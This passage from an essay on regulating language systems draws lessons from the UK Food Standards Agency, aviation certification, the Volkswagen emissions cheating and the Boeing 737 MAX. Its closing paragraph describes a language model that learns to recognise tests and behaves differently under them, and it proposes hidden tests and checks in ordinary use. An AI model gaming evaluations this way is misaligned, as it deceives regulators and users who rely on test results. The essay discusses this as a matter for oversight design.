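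The legal minimum for food safety is mostly a process standard. Food businesses must identify and control the points where food could become unsafe, and the law also sets numerical limits for bacteria in some products. Local councils inspect most businesses, while the Food Standards Agency checks meat plants in England and Wales.

This reform was meant to build public trust, but nobody measured that trust properly beforehand. The FSA began surveying public confidence in 2000, and a health minister told Parliament that the agriculture ministry had conducted no similar surveys before then (Hansard, 2002).

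| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| October 2000 | 52% viewed the new agency positively |
| Published February 2002 | About 80% of people who knew of it trusted it |
| March 2010 | 50% rated it an organisation they could trust |
| July to October 2020 | 75% of people with some knowledge of it trusted it |
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 78% |
| April to July 2023 | 69% |
| May to August 2025 | 79% |

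The first result comes from Just Food, which covers the industry. The apparent fall from 80 to 50 per cent is mostly uninterpretable because the agency changed its questions and methods. Atkinson (2010), in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, also reports a rise from 44 to 50 per cent in three months, and thinks the likely cause was the wording, order and response scale. The Food Standards Agency's figures from 2020 onwards, in *Food and You 2 trends* and *Food and You 2* (2026), are much easier to compare.

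Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines* reported that the share of people concerned about BSE itself fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2002. In a different survey, it was 16 per cent by 2010.

*Recuperating from BSE* (Wales, Harvey and Warde, 2006) examines how the UK, the country at the centre of the crisis, came to have Europe's highest reported trust in food safety. It credits both the Food Standards Agency and the growing power of supermarkets, which increasingly controlled their suppliers. A new regulator alone might have achieved less. For language systems, the closest equivalent to a supermarket would be a health service or education ministry large enough to reject a bad product and make its supplier fix it.

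Trust in the FSA also depends on things the agency cannot control. When trust in the FSA fell by nine points in 2023, British newspapers were reporting widely on misconduct in government, and trust in government was falling too. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* finds that most of the change came from people who now neither trusted nor distrusted the agency. Only 2 per cent distrusted it. An AI regulator could lose support in the same way, even if the systems it regulates stayed the same.

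The same review describes research in six countries which found that, where people trusted food, strong trust in the state made up for distrust of companies. This suggests a regulator could also compensate for distrust of AI companies, but only if the public trusts the regulator. The review also warns that outside certification can make people more sceptical if they already worry about how complex the food system is.

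Confirmed BSE cases in British cattle fell from about 37,000 in 1992 to about 1,400 in 2000, mainly because of controls on animal feed that came before the Food Standards Agency. The agency therefore restored, or helped restore, public trust after others had largely dealt with the danger.

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) appears to have reduced food poisoning. From 2014 it tested supermarket chickens for the bacterium campylobacter and published the results for each major retailer. The share of highly contaminated birds fell from 19 per cent in the first year to 7 per cent in late 2016, and the FSA estimated 100,000 fewer human cases that year. Shops had a reason to improve because customers could compare them.

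Restaurants have hygiene ratings from 0 to 5, often shown on a sticker by the door. In a 2025 survey, 55 per cent of people had checked a rating in the previous year, compared with between 41 and 44 per cent in earlier surveys. A single number about the restaurant someone is about to eat in is far easier to use than a model card.

### Proof and near misses in aviation

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later the United States created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the maker must prove to the FAA that the design meets detailed safety rules. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

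No test programme could demonstrate this directly. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose two independent units can each control the aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is:

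1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This calculation depends on the two units failing independently. If one faulty sensor can disable both, the real risk could be 100,000 times higher.

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn TWA pilots.

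In 1976 the United States started a confidential reporting scheme for aviation. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Independent investigators examine serious accidents and publish what they find.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated that the worldwide risk of flying fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, navigation and training contributed, and much of that progress came from investigating failures. Nobody can say how much certification achieved by itself.

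No comparable record of trust exists for those decades, but recent polls suggest that trust falls quickly after a crash. In AP-NORC polls, 71 per cent of Americans considered air travel safe in early 2024, compared with 64 per cent in February 2025, shortly after a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this sequence from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually admitted installing the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

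Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than the standard allowed, while the BMW generally stayed within it. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

Steven Barrett of MIT and his colleagues estimated that the extra pollution Volkswagen's cars emitted in the United States up to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths. No doctor could attribute a particular death to the cars, which helps explain why the cheating lasted so long.

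Researchers have measured effects on buyers more than on trust in regulators. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that the Volkswagen emissions scandal also reduced other German carmakers' sales in the United States, which suggests that one company's dishonesty can harm a whole group. Yet Volkswagen sold a record 10.3 million vehicles worldwide in 2016. Many people may have distrusted the company but still liked its cars, or may not have cared much about emissions. Neither result shows whether people lost confidence in emissions tests.

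Regulators made the tests harder for cars to recognise. Within days, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under other driving conditions. The EU introduced road tests for new models in 2017, and since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. The first European road test still allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because measurements on the road are less precise.

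### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS, which relied on only one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had judged that an MCAS failure would not be catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within seconds. That judgement made a single sensor acceptable. During development Boeing also increased how far the software could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Important FAA officials did not know about the change and were relying on an out-of-date description.

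The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Such delegation is common because manufacturers know their aircraft best and the agency has limited staff. But investigators for the US House of Representatives found conflicts of interest, and some of these employees felt pressure from managers. The FAA had a strong safety record, but its certificate depended on information that Boeing had not fully shared.

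In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in December 2020, 57 per cent of Americans said they would be unlikely to fly on a Boeing 737 MAX after hearing about its safety problems, and 45 per cent said they would still be unlikely to if it had been back in service for six months. Airlines have since returned to using the aircraft widely, but full planes do not prove that trust has recovered, because passengers seldom choose a flight by the type of aircraft.

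Other regulators also became less willing to rely on the FAA. Europe's aviation authority did its own review before allowing the aircraft to return to service.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event, and the FAA required new simulator training. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and only partly restored that power in September 2025.

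The Boeing case is a warning about the EU AI Act, under which the makers of most high-risk language systems will assess their own products. Delegating assessment to Boeing was only part of the problem. The regulator also lacked an accurate account of how the aircraft had changed since the original assessment, and regulators are likely to face this problem often with software.

### Physical limits and open-ended language

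An appliance standard can set one current limit for every toaster because human bodies respond to electricity in broadly similar ways, and that limit will still make sense in 20 years. No equivalent limit exists for a wrong word, which may be harmless in a restaurant review and fatal in a prescription. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) covers only "reasonably foreseeable hazards", which are manageable in number for an appliance but not for a general chatbot that can receive almost any request.

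Narrow language systems are more like appliances than general-purpose ones are, because their requirements can be listed. A hospital, for example, can list the drugs and doses that an AI scribe must record correctly. People would still have to judge how many errors are acceptable, whereas a committee writing an appliance standard can start from what electricity does to the body.

Aviation's failure-rate calculations do not work well for language models. An engineer can measure how often a pump fails, but a language model has no separate spelling or dialect component with a known failure rate. Running two models and comparing their answers may help, but models trained on similar text could make the same mistake. The calculations work better for conventional safeguards around the model, such as a program that blocks any dose above a set maximum.

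### Stable products and frequent updates

India has revised its appliance standard seven times since first publishing it in 1951, and went 29 years without a revision between 1979 and 2008. A kettle doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but a language system may change every month.

The difference is shrinking, because cars and appliances now contain software too. The 2020 appliance standard sets requirements for cybersecurity and remote communication. According to the National Academies, most rules for safety-critical products already require makers to control changes, test them and have the product certified again. Language systems need the same principle, but full aircraft-style certification after every update would be far too slow.

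### Visible injuries and scattered harm

Harm from a language system can be harder to notice than an electric shock or a plane crash, which brings investigators within hours. A student whose essay loses five marks because of her dialect may never suspect the automated grader, and one low mark would not prove that it is biased. Somebody has to compare marks across many students, much as the West Virginia researchers had to measure exhaust that drivers could not see.

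Bias in an automated grader, like the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars, is harder for users to notice than a fault in a kettle, so a regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss it. Fewer complaints would also be poor evidence that a standard was working, because people might just have stopped looking.

A robustness standard would most often address small harms, spread over people who cannot compare their results with anyone else's. Other harms from language systems are visible to the people they affect, such as the Palestinian worker arrested over a mistranslated greeting.

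### Features worth copying

Several practices do not depend on physical limits and could work for language systems with some changes.

| Practice | Where it comes from | Use for language systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting near misses | Aviation | Carries over, and users' corrections can supply many of the reports |
| Independent testers who get the product as customers do | Crash tests | Carries over if they use ordinary accounts that the maker cannot identify |
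| Hidden or varied tests | Emissions tests after Volkswagen | Carries over, but testers must keep writing new material |
| A simple public score | Crash tests and restaurant hygiene | Carries over for one specific use, with a date and version |
| Fresh approval after a change | Aviation | Carries over in part, with automated tests for small updates |
| One physical limit for all products | Appliances | Does not carry over |
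| Risk calculated from the failure rates of parts | Aviation | Does not carry over to the model, but may work for safeguards around it |

The National Academies committee wants a publicly funded, independent body to test safety-critical systems that use machine learning and publish the results, as happens with crash tests. Makers would have to report accidents and near misses to it. Experts would regularly update and randomise the tests to include recent failures and stop companies from designing products around known questions. These proposals fit language systems well, although the committee was not writing specifically about them.

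Near misses with language systems may be easier to collect than those in aviation. Every time a clinician changes a drug name in an AI scribe's draft, the software could save the original and the correction. A regulator could then see which drugs and accents lead to errors before a patient receives the wrong medicine. Some edits are not corrections, so people would need to check a sample, and patients' details would need protection. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would not normally cover an error that a doctor catches in time, so a standard would have to provide for these reports separately.

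Hidden tests need more care for language models than they did for cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model that has learned to recognise tests may contain no such readable instruction, so checks in ordinary use, like the West Virginia road tests, matter even more.
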